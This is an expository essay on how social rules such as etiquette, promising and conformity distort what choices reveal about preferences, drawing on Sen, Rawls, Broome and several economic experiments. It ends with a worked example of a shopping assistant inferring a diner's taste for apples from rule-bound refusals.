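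Adding options to a menu can also change a sensible person's choice for reasons unrelated to manners. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak. The waiter then mentions that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve snails, and he wouldn't order steak at a poor one. In a similar example of Sen's, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

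Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these cases from that of the apple. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without mentioning the menu, and the snails are only evidence of that quality. If a friend had told him that the kitchen was good, he would have ordered steak from the short menu too. Maria cares about the set of options itself, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. Nothing she could learn about the apple's quality would make it polite to take it.

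A person may also choose differently to protest how a menu came about. Someone who would pick the government's newspaper from a well-stocked stand may refuse to read it once the government has banned the others. An observer who recorded only the titles on sale would find this as puzzling as Maria's choices at dinner.

### Why guests leave the best chair

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen describes a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it, but she takes a plainer one when she has to choose for herself.

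Sen gives four explanations for this kind of behaviour. Suppose each is true of a different guest:

- Ines expects to benefit later from a reputation for being considerate.
- Jonas thinks it would be morally wrong to grab the best chair before anyone else can have it.
- Kemi wouldn't enjoy the looks she would get if she made a dash for it.
- Luis follows the convention about how to behave at parties, without thinking about his reputation, his comfort or ethics.

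All four take a plain chair, though they would find the good one more comfortable. They differ in what they care about besides comfort, so they would react differently if the circumstances changed. Ines would take the good chair if she were sure nobody would hear of it. Jonas would take it if he learned that everyone else preferred to stand. Kemi would take it if the others were looking the other way. Luis might not take it even if he were alone in the garden, unless somebody told him the convention was different here.

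A fifth guest, Petra, has a bad back and really does prefer a hard chair. The host's records of the five guests would be identical. If he relied on those records to please them at the next party, he would give everyone a hard chair, and only Petra would get the kind she prefers.

Jonas's motive is an example of what Sen called commitment, which he contrasted with sympathy in *Rational Fools* (1977). *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage that illustrates the difference. Someone who feels sick from knowing about torture shows sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but is ready to help stop it shows commitment.

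In a later paper, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that adding other people's comfort to the list of things that Jonas wants may not be enough to account for commitment, because people can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish ones. Suppose an elderly guest is slowly crossing the lawn towards the good chair, and a ruder guest is about to get there first. If Jonas's goal is the elderly guest's comfort, he should sit in the chair himself and then give it up. If he is committed to a rule against taking the best seat, he may stay where he is. The people who were reluctant to cut down one forest to save ten may have been following a similar rule.

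### Rules that create the options

Etiquette only restricts what people do with options they would have anyway, such as taking an apple or sitting in a chair. Other options exist only because people follow certain rules. The philosopher John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, illustrates this with baseball. Outside a game of baseball, people can still throw a ball, run, or swing a specially shaped piece of wood, but they can't steal a base or strike out, because running and swinging count as those actions only under the rules of the game. Rawls calls an activity that depends on rules in this way a practice.

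He contrasts the rules of a practice with rules of thumb. Suppose someone has to decide several times whether to tell a dying person what their illness is, and concludes each time that it is kinder not to. They might then adopt a rule of thumb against telling. People could be ill, ask questions and receive answers without such a rule, and it makes sense to set it aside when a case looks unusual. The rules of baseball, by contrast, are rules of a practice. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole on this occasion, the kindest response would be to assume they were joking.

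Promising is also a practice, according to Rawls. Saying "I promise" binds a person only because people share an understanding that one keeps promises. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that others can plan. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it seemed best on the whole has not understood what a promise is. The practice allows some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, and a person may consider whether one applies.

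Suppose that on Monday Maria promises to help Tom move house on Saturday. On Friday someone offers her a ticket to a concert on Saturday, but she turns it down and carries Tom's boxes. She is choosing between keeping a promise and breaking one, and neither option would exist without the practice of promising. An observer who records her options only as carrying boxes and going to a concert will infer that she would rather carry boxes than hear music. Her decision on Monday is better evidence of how much she wanted to help Tom, because she was free to say no then.

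The observer can still learn something from Saturday's choice. Rawls's argument is about how people can justify what they do, and people who understand promises sometimes break them to go to a concert. So the observer can infer that Maria didn't want to hear the concert badly enough to break her word, which is a much weaker conclusion than that she preferred the boxes to the concert.

Someone who doesn't know the practice may not even be able to list the options. In baseball, a batter who misses three times is out and has to leave the plate. An observer who had never heard of the game might see him walk back to the bench and conclude that he would rather sit than bat. This is the same mistake as inferring that Maria likes the sea view because she took the coast road on a day when the motorway was closed.

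Friendship seems to be like promising in this respect, if Raz is right that shared conventions help define what a friend is. Maria could take the million dollars for Tom, just as a batter can refuse to leave the field, but she would no longer be taking part in the practice of friendship.

Rawls accepts that there are many borderline cases, and the last apple may be one. Maria could take it even if there were no rule of etiquette, but taking it is rude, and leaving it is a courtesy to the next guest, only because of the rule. Describing her options as "apple" and "nothing" leaves out the courtesy.

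### Putting the rule inside the preference

Sen's best-known solution is to describe the options more fully. A culmination outcome is the bare result, such as who ends up in which chair. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about, with details such as who did the choosing and what else was on the menu. The guest at the garden party can then have a perfectly ordinary ranking:

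1. She sits in the comfortable chair because the host put her there.
2. She sits in a plain chair that she chose herself.
3. She sits in the comfortable chair after grabbing it.

Maria's choices at dinner also become consistent if she ranks taking an apple and leaving another first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. At the first dinner, she could take the last apple or nothing, and she took nothing. At the second, she could take an apple and leave another, or take nothing, and she took an apple. She chose the higher-ranked option each time.

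The same method produced the ranking that fitted Maria's refusals to buy and sell friends. Both rankings fit her choices, but each combines two things that an observer might want to separate. For example, ranking "taking nothing" above "taking the last apple" reflects Maria's manners as much as her taste in fruit.

A more general objection is that an observer who may redescribe options freely can make any behaviour look consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show this by including the whole menu in the description of each option. Taking an apple from a basket of one is then a different option from taking an apple from a basket of two, and the same goes for taking nothing. No option appears on two menus, so a person's choices from different menus can never conflict. She passes the consistency test whatever she chooses, so passing it is no longer evidence of anything.

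The philosopher John Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument, which concerns a man called Maurice. Offered Rome or a stay at home, Maurice stays at home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or a stay at home, he goes mountaineering. This is a cycle, so no ranking of the three fits. But Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if he has just turned down the mountains, and doesn't if he has only turned down Rome. With two kinds of staying at home, he has a consistent ranking:

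1. Staying at home instead of going to Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home instead of going mountaineering

Broome argues that if Maurice may always split an option in two when his choices form a cycle, then the requirement not to have cyclical preferences doesn't constrain him at all. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises attempts to rescue the principles of rational choice from counterexamples in this way.

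Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A variant lets Maurice describe the outcomes as finely as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between them when no difference between them justifies a preference. Under either version, Maurice is consistent if not wanting to look like a coward is a good reason for going up a mountain. If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home count as equally good and his preferences are cyclical again. Maria does better on this test. Unlike the colour of the bowl, the fact that taking the last apple leaves none for the next guest is a respectable reason for treating that choice differently.

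Anyone who applies this test has to decide which reasons are good, and no record of choices can settle that. Broome considers this a serious problem for followers of David Hume who hold that no preference is irrational on its own and that only inconsistent combinations of preferences are. Mamou thinks these Humeans can avoid the problem. In his view, decision theorists have always assumed that the description of a choice includes everything the person cares about, and their theory doesn't cover whether the description is legitimate. He concludes that philosophers need a separate theory of how people represent their options.

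James Dreier suggested a less demanding test, which is whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. We could ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the kind of staying at home that involves turning down only Rome. Nobody could face this choice, since the mountains would have to be both on offer and not on offer. But if Maurice says he would stay at home, he evidently regards the two kinds of staying at home as different.

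Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Dreier's question about staying at home would reveal nothing unusual, because the menu changes what being in Rome is like for her, not what staying at home is like. To be safe, we would have to ask about every option on every menu that includes it.

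Dreier's test still seems closer than Broome's to what an observer needs. Suppose a superstitious guest never takes an apple from a basket of thirteen. Broome's principle presumably doesn't allow the number to count, so on his view her choices are inconsistent. That may be right about her rationality, but an observer who wants to predict her choices or know what bothers her has to include the number in the description, because she minds it.

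Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a compromise between describing too little about each option and describing everything. In their framework, taking an apple from one basket is the same option as taking it from another unless the two acts differ in a feature that matters to the rule. For Maria, that feature is whether the fruit is the last of its kind. This description could turn out to be wrong. If the next basket holds one apple and two bananas and Maria takes the apple, she has taken a last apple when she could have taken nothing. At the first dinner, she took nothing when she could have taken the last apple. Her choices are then inconsistent even under the fuller description, and the observer has to look for some other concern or accept that she isn't following a stable ranking.

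### Keeping the rule outside as a constraint

Bossert and Suzumura change which comparisons the observer may draw from a choice, and leave the options "apple" and "nothing" as they are. They represent a rule as a list N of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the rule forbids choosing option w from menu S. For Maria, N contains only the pair ({nothing, apple}, apple). The menu with two apples isn't on the list, so she may choose anything from it.

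An option is admissible on a menu if N doesn't forbid it there, and every menu must have at least one admissible option. Now let R stand for the relation "at least as good as". Maria's choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is some R such that, for every menu S that she faces and every option x on it,

she chooses x from S if and only if x is admissible on S, and x R y for every admissible y on S.

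If N is empty, this is the ordinary definition of choices that fit a preference. Otherwise, the chosen option has to be at least as good as the other admissible options, but needn't be better than those the rule excludes.

At the first dinner, taking nothing is the only admissible option, so Maria's choice shows only that taking nothing is at least as good as itself. At the second dinner, all three options are admissible and she takes an apple, so an apple is at least as good as nothing. If R is a complete and transitive ranking, the apple must be strictly better, because otherwise "nothing" would also have been among her choices. The observer therefore correctly infers that Maria prefers an apple to nothing.

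If Maria chooses only the first apple, the definition implies that it is better than the second, although the two are identical. Under the same definition, however, an observer can also record several options as chosen from one menu, meaning that any of them would have been acceptable to her. If the observer records both apples as chosen, the definition implies that they are equally good and that both are better than nothing.

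Bossert and Suzumura also prove which patterns of choice fit their definition. Maria reveals x to be at least as good as y if she chooses x from some menu on which y is admissible. A suitable relation R exists if and only if she chooses an admissible option from a menu whenever she has revealed it to be at least as good as every admissible option on that menu. For R to be a complete and transitive ranking, this must also hold when the comparisons run through a chain of other options.

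So Maria could still fail the test. Suppose the only rule is not to take the last apple, and she takes one when there are two but takes nothing when there are three. Refusing all three reveals that taking nothing is at least as good for her as taking any of them. Taking nothing should then have been among her choices when there were two, and it wasn't. No preference relation fits both choices, so the observer has either misunderstood the rule or missed something else, perhaps that she had already eaten.

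The two solutions also lead to different predictions. Suppose the host notices the single apple and asks Maria to finish it. The rule against taking the last one presumably no longer applies, so the observer can delete the pair from N and predict that she will take the apple. With comprehensive outcomes, "the last apple, at the host's request" is a new option, and Maria's old ranking doesn't determine where it belongs. Treating the rule as a constraint is therefore more useful for predicting what Maria would do without it. But if she had left the apple because another guest looked hungry, the host's request wouldn't change her mind, and the prediction would be wrong.

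Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey social rules. They imagine someone who is extremely fond of mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the only mango in the bowl, though he would politely leave a single pear. Bossert and Suzumura's definition doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the rule is absolute and that everything chosen is admissible. Comprehensive outcomes do allow for it, because he can rank taking the last mango above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last pear. These choices also show roughly how much the rule matters to him.

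They also point out that a person's choice can depend on the menu even when no rule forbids any of the options. An arbitrator, for example, may try to ensure that neither side in a dispute falls much further short of its best possible result than the other. If one side's best results are no longer possible, the arbitrator may change the settlement, although no rule excluded the original one.

Even when a rule forbids something, it can be hard to say what. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner tried to capture polite behaviour with the maxim that one should never choose the uniquely largest piece. In their formal version, a person whose menu has a single best option takes the second-best. Bossert and Suzumura reply that this makes little sense for a basket with one apple and one orange. If Maria prefers apples, she can take the apple without being impolite, because for all she knows everyone else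 prefers oranges.

Sen used both approaches. Besides comprehensive outcomes, he described a person who first restricts herself to a permissible set of options and then looks for the best one in it. He seems right to use both, because people probably follow rules in both ways. Luis may never consider the comfortable chair, so a list of forbidden options describes him well. Kemi weighs the comfort of the chair against the looks she would get, so her distaste for those looks belongs among her preferences. But both take the plain chair, so an observer at the party couldn't tell which description fits which guest.

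### When the observer doesn't know the rule

Bossert and Suzumura's method recovers Maria's taste for apples because the observer starts with the correct list N. Now suppose the observer doesn't know the rule and may try any list. Assume that Maria chooses exactly one option from each menu, and let N forbid every option that she didn't choose:

N = all pairs (S, w) such that w is on the menu S and she doesn't choose w from S.

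Each menu then has only one admissible option, the one Maria chose. The definition requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every admissible option, so here it only has to be at least as good as itself. That is true under any reflexive relation (one in which everything is at least as good as itself), so every reflexive relation fits everything Maria does. This follows directly from Bossert and Suzumura's definition, but it is not one of the theorems in their paper.

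Three options form six ordered pairs, and in each pair the first option either is or isn't at least as good as the second. That gives 2⁶ = 64 reflexive relations, and all 64 fit. In some of them Maria loves apples, in others she detests them, and in one she can't compare any two of the options. Each ranking of soup, salad and pie matched only one of the diner's 24 possible patterns of choice when there was no rule, but it fits all 24 if she might be following an unknown rule.

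The assumption that Maria chooses exactly one option matters a little. If an observer records both apples as chosen from the same menu, both are admissible, so any relation that fits the record must make them equally good. Even then, the record would not show whether she prefers apples to nothing.

One reply is that this list isn't a real social rule, because it amounts to "do whatever Maria does", which nobody teaches as a rule. Rawls insists that people who take part in a practice know its rules and can teach them to others, and it is reasonable to require something similar of etiquette. An observer who considers only rules that a group could share and learn can dismiss this one.

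But an ordinary rule can leave just as much open if the menus are unhelpful. Suppose an observer sees Maria leave a single apple at one dinner, a single pear at another and a single slice of cake at a third. If she follows a rule against taking the last one, taking nothing was her only admissible option each time, so again every reflexive preference relation fits her choices. If she follows no such rule, she prefers taking nothing to taking any of the three. The observer could learn more from a dinner with two apples in the basket, as long as Maria wasn't also following some other rule, such as waiting for the host to start.

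There is a similar result about unknown planners in inverse reinforcement learning, where an unsuitable guess about how a person makes decisions can take the place of the unsuitable rule. Free redescription causes a related but different problem. If every menu creates new options, Maria's choices still determine which option she ranks highest on each menu, but they imply nothing about the next menu. Her choices don't even determine how she ranks the options in front of her if the rule is unknown.

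Bossert and Suzumura believe that their method allows Sen's criticism and the theory of revealed preference to coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right. Whether an observer puts the rule into the options or keeps it on a separate list, he has to know beforehand that Maria cares about it and what it requires, because neither method can infer this from her choices. Sen claimed that one can't judge her consistency without that kind of knowledge.

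They add that when an economist finds a violation, the person may have chosen inconsistently, the economist may have failed to describe the options as the person sees them, or both. Since people can have any number of concerns, nobody can be sure that the description is complete.

An observer can still find some rules more plausible than others by watching other people as well as Maria. If many guests take an apple from a full basket but leave the last one, a shared rule explains this better than each guest happening not to want an apple when only one is left. The observer could then use that rule to interpret what Maria does, but he still wouldn't know whether she follows it for her reputation, her conscience or her comfort, or just because it is the rule.

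## How far do social rules move people's choices from what they want?

An observer who knows that guests leave the last apple still doesn't know how much they wanted it. Maria may have been hungry, or she may have barely noticed the fruit. Experimenters can measure the rule's effect by offering people the same goods while changing something that matters to the rule, such as whether anyone will know what they chose. The more their choices change, the more the rule was affecting them.

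### Giving money at the door

Someone who gives $5 to a charity collector may want the charity to have the money, or she may just hate saying no to the person in front of her. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated these motives by warning some people that a collector was coming.

Between April and October 2008, collectors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-known local children's hospital, and others for a hurricane research centre in another state. One group of households had no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, which gave the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

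Someone who likes giving should welcome the warning. She can make sure she is at home, or send the money another way if she has to go out. Someone who gives only under pressure should tick the box or hide.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut this share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by nearly a quarter. The plain flyer had no effect on the share who gave, perhaps because it brought in some willing givers and kept away as many reluctant ones. The flyer with the box reduced the share who gave by 28% for the hospital (from a baseline of 7%) and by 40% for the research centre (from 5%), almost entirely because fewer people gave $10 or less. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by post or online.

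The hospital result is less certain than it looks from these figures. In the raw data, slightly more households gave to the hospital when they had the box (7.9% against 6.8%). The fall appears only after the researchers adjust for who collected, where and when. They had good reason to adjust, since they didn't run every version in every period, but the adjusted fall for the hospital alone could still be due to chance. It is statistically significant only for the two charities combined.

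DellaVigna and colleagues argue against two other explanations. If the box had made the charities look worse, large gifts should have fallen too. If people liked the charities and only disliked talking to strangers, some of them should have posted a cheque. The second argument is less convincing for small gifts, because few people would post a cheque for $5.

They also used the data to estimate how unpleasant it is to refuse. Giving the hospital's collector nothing was as unpleasant as losing $3.75, and the unpleasantness shrank steadily to zero as the gift rose to $10. If Maria values each dollar that reaches the hospital at 70 cents, giving $10 brings her $7 worth of satisfaction and leaves her $3 worse off than if nobody had come to the door. Refusing would leave her $3.75 worse off, so she gives the $10, even though she would rather have been out.

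They estimate that about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit. The rest didn't want to give, or gave more than they wanted to. The average visit left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 72 cents, of which 24 cents remained after paying the collector. Visits for the hospital did more harm than visits for the research centre, because people found the popular charity harder to refuse. The exact figures depend on the model. The estimated cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00 under other assumptions about how generosity varies between people, but the share of donors who were glad of the visit stayed close to half.

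Doorstep gifts are a small part of what most people give, and the researchers warn that people may have quite different motives for their main donations.

### Paying to leave quietly

Economists have often studied generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money and lets her share it with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept whatever he gets. On average, players give away 20–30% of the money. Since the stranger can't reward or punish them, many economists concluded that players care about his welfare or about fairness.

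Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, added a way for players to leave the game. A player first decided how to divide $10 between herself and a stranger. Before the stranger had heard anything about the game, the experimenters offered the player $9 to drop it. If she accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

In terms of money, leaving with $9 is a mistake whether the player wants money for herself or for the stranger. She could stay and keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of 40 players left in the first experiment, and 9 of 21 left when the researchers repeated it. Of the 43 players who had planned to give something, 17 took the $9 and left the stranger with nothing.

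In another version, the stranger received any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task, so he would not know that anyone had divided money with him. Only 1 of 24 players paid to leave this game. Players in the previous version therefore probably did not leave just because someone suggested it or to avoid a difficult decision. They seem to have left because of what the stranger would think. Players also planned smaller gifts in the private version ($1.79 on average, compared with $2.67), though with so few players this difference could be due to chance.

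Dana and colleagues compare their result with a telephone experiment from 1973. A Black caller told white Americans that he had dialled the wrong number with his last coin, and asked them to ring for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but more likely to hang up before he could make it.

A simple formula can explain why someone would pay to leave:

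U = X − m − α × |μ − m|

Here X is the money the player starts with, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the stranger expects, and α is how much she minds departing from his expectations. Suppose she starts with $10, thinks he expects $5, and has an α of 2. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 to her, and giving $5 is worth 5. If she leaves, he expects nothing, and this is worth 9 to her. If α is only 0.5, keeping everything is worth 7.5, which is more than giving $5 but still less than leaving.

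An observer who saw only their gifts would call one of these players generous and the other selfish, even though in the formula neither cares whether the stranger is better off.

Expectations can also discourage generosity. Some players said afterwards that people ought to keep the whole $10 and that others expected them to. Some of these players might have given more if they had thought giving was normal.

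### Adding the option to take

Changing people's options can reveal a social rule even when nobody can leave the game. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave two strangers $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to divide. Other dictators could also take some of the stranger's money.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
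|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a single dollar halved the share of givers, although people could still give any amount they could have given before. Switching to taking seems to explain only part of the drop. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 people took the dollar, which leaves about 43% who neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the ordinary game.

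If everyone ranked the options in a fixed order, adding a new option could draw people away from the existing ones but couldn't make any of them more popular. This is the contraction condition applied to many people. The rise from 29% to 43% violates this condition, though the groups are too small to rule out chance. The fall in giving is statistically clear.

List suggests that the available options change what the social rule requires. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when a player can only give, but it looks fairly decent when she can also take. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found the same reversal and drew the stronger conclusion that generosity in these games may be an artefact of experimentation.

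That conclusion is too strong if it means that the behaviour occurs only in laboratories. Whether a dinner guest takes an apple also depends on what else is in the basket. And even in the games that allowed taking, not everyone took as much as they could. When both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, two-thirds of the dictators neither took money from the stranger nor gave any.

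The menu of options may also have changed what players believed. When an experimenter allows taking, players might infer that the money is free to take, much as diners might infer from snails on a menu that the restaurant is good. In that case, some of the change in their choices came from new information about who was entitled to the money.

### Users who would pay for everyone to quit

Donors and dictators can avoid a rule by avoiding one person, but a rule that all of one's friends follow is harder to avoid. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked US college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main samples contained 371 active TikTok users and 235 active Instagram users.

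The researchers asked for three valuations. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit while everyone else carried on, and $39 to quit when the other participating students at their university were quitting too. They would have paid $24 to have all these students' accounts, including their own, closed at once.

If we count everyone quitting as zero, these averages give a value to each situation a user could be in:

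| | Others stay on TikTok | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She quits | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off staying whatever the others do, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they quit. But if everyone stays for this reason, they each end up at −$24, when they would be at zero if everyone quit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though the figures are averages and may not match any individual student.

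A user in this position isn't making a mistake, unlike the person who eats crisps without noticing. The researchers point out that people with perfect self-control and accurate expectations can still be caught in the trap, so correcting for bias wouldn't reveal it. When the researchers asked users who would rather live without the platform why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

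The researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps, where friends' choices matter much less, to check whether students just liked the idea of switching off other people's phones. These users wanted $49 to give up the apps alone and still wanted $17 if everyone gave them up, so asking about collective quitting doesn't automatically produce a negative value.

The evidence for a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Instagram users wanted $47 to quit alone and would have paid $6 for everyone to quit, but their answers varied so widely that the $6 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept everyone quitting, according to the appendix by Bursztyn and colleagues. Still, 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit, compared with 60% of TikTok users.

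Who took part and what they believed may also have affected the results. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join a study that might close their accounts. The researchers promised to carry out the collective shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought the shutdown more likely were more willing to pay for it, so doubts about whether it would happen may have made the trap look smaller than it is.

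In a policy brief based on the experiment, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) have since discussed what governments might do about products that people feel pressured to use and wish did not exist. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, reports that researchers at the University of New South Wales similarly concluded that a platform can keep its users without addicting them if being off it is worse than being on it.

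### A rule that most people privately reject

TikTok users are right that their friends are on TikTok, but people can also conform because they are wrong about what others think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% had a wife working outside the home. An observer might reasonably infer that the other husbands opposed their wives working outside the home.

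The researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid them for accurate guesses about how the others in the room had answered. About three-quarters underestimated how many had agreed, although the average man knew half of the people there.

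Such a mistake can persist because of what the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". People misstate their preferences in public because they expect disapproval, which makes the disapproval seem more widespread than it is. In a further survey, most of the misperception was among men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives.

The researchers next told a random half of the men in Riyadh how many in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who hadn't heard the figure, 23% chose the app. Hearing it raised this share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated how many others agreed, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%.

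Three to five months later, the wives of the men who had heard the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16% compared with 6%) and to have had an interview (6% compared with 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them were working.

The researchers also told some women directly about the men's support. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. Hearing about the men's support raised that share by 15 percentage points.

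The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To test this, the researchers gave half of a national sample of about 1,500 men a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with. For some of these men, the list included an extra item about women's work. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% agreed with that item, close to the 82% who agreed when asked openly.

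*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns in the answers to questions about how women's work affects the family.

A man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job. About two-thirds of the men who had heard the true figure still took the gift card. Misperception explains some of the gap between 87% support and 4% employment, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the rest reflects what husbands or wives want.

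### Isn't avoiding shame a preference too?

A defender of revealed preference can accept all of these results without seeing them as a problem. People dislike disappointing a collector, looking selfish or being left out, and these dislikes are preferences like any other. Dana and colleagues included one of these dislikes in a utility function, and the function explained choices that had looked contradictory. On this view, a donor who gives $10 to get rid of a collector has revealed what she prefers.

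This is right but incomplete. The donor does prefer giving $10 to refusing when a collector is standing there expecting something. A student prefers being on TikTok to being off it when her friends are on it. These are preferences within a practice, because they depend on the rule and on everyone else's participation. They help predict what people will do while the practice lasts, and they matter to anyone who wants to spare people embarrassment.

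A preference over a practice concerns whether to have the practice at all. The student's choice to stay on TikTok is no evidence about this. She stays because staying is worth −$24 to her and quitting alone is worth −$79. If both figures were $100 higher, staying would be worth $76 and quitting alone $21. She would still want $55 to quit alone, but she would be glad that TikTok exists. She would open the app equally often in both cases, so a recommender system that learns from records of her use could not distinguish them. Those records don't show how she values a campus without TikTok, because she can't choose that when she picks up her phone.

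The defender could answer that the researchers found this out by offering students another choice. That is a good answer, and it means the problem is which choices people get. They rarely get to choose whether a practice exists. Students can't normally close TikTok for their whole campus, and nobody can offer Maria a world without friendship.

Quietly avoiding a practice doesn't reveal whether someone wants it to exist either. A household that ticks the "do not disturb" box would rather not meet the collector that day, but it may still be glad that collectors call on the neighbours and that the hospital gets the money.

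People can also resent a rule on a particular occasion and still want to keep it. Maria might much rather have gone to the concert on Saturday than carried Tom's boxes, but she probably wouldn't want to live in a world where nobody could rely on a promise. So evidence that a rule changed someone's choice doesn't by itself show that she would be better off without the rule.

### Changes that expose a rule

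These experiments suggest several ways to find out what the rule about the last apple does to Maria's choices:

- Leave her alone with the basket, where nobody will know who took the fruit. If she now takes the apple, she probably cared about being seen. If she leaves it, she may be following her conscience or a habit, or she may not want an apple.
- Offer her a quiet way out, such as leaving the table before the basket arrives, at the cost of missing coffee. If she pays that cost, she finds the situation unpleasant. But Sen's guest who thinks it wrong to take the best chair would have no need to escape, so staying put doesn't mean that no rule is at work.
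- Change the menu, as the second apple did. This works only if the change doesn't also alter her beliefs, for instance about how much food the host has.
- Tell her what the other guests privately think of the rule. If she then takes the apple, she had been conforming to an opinion that they didn't hold.
- Let the whole table decide whether to drop the rule, using a secret ballot so that nobody has to look greedy. This is the only change on the list that asks about the practice itself, and Maria may vote to keep a rule that has just cost her an apple.

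## What does a learning system conclude from refusals and rule-bound choices?

An experimenter can leave Maria alone with the fruit basket or let the whole table vote on the rule, but a learning system usually has only a record of what was on offer and what she took. Suppose a shopping assistant, a program that orders her groceries, uses such a record to work out whether she likes apples. She does, but she never takes the last one because that would be rude.

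### Five dinners with one apple

The assistant starts with even odds that Maria likes or dislikes apples. Taking an apple scores +1 if she likes them and −1 if she dislikes them, and taking nothing scores 0. The assistant also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, as in the example of her drive to work. When the basket holds one apple, the probability that she leaves it is

- 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 if she likes apples
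- 1/(1 + 1/e) = 0.73 if she dislikes them

Leaving the apple is therefore e times (about 2.7 times) as likely if she dislikes apples. After five such dinners, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. The odds are now 148 to 1 that she dislikes apples, a probability of 99.3%, and the assistant stops ordering them.

Now suppose a different assistant allows for a rule against taking the last apple. It gives the rule a 50% chance of existing, whatever Maria's tastes are, and assumes that she always obeys it if it exists. Under the rule she is certain to leave a single apple, so her refusals fit both tastes equally well. This assistant has four possibilities to consider, each with a starting probability of 25%:

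| Possibility | Probability of five refusals | After the five dinners | After a dinner with two apples, where she takes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes apples, no rule | 0.27⁵ = 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Dislikes apples, no rule | 0.73⁵ = 0.209 | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Likes apples, rule | 1 | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Dislikes apples, rule | 1 | 45.2% | 31.2% |

To get the third column, we divide each number in the second by that column's total, 2.21. The two rows in which she dislikes apples add up to about 55%, so the assistant has learned very little about her taste. It has learned more about the rule, which now has a probability of about 90%.

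At the sixth dinner the basket holds two apples, and Maria takes one, which the rule allows. If the apples count as separate options, she takes one with probability 2e/(1 + 2e) = 0.84 if she likes apples and (2/e)/(1 + 2/e) = 0.42 if she dislikes them. Multiplying each row by the matching figure and rescaling gives the last column, where the probability that she dislikes apples has dropped to about 38%.

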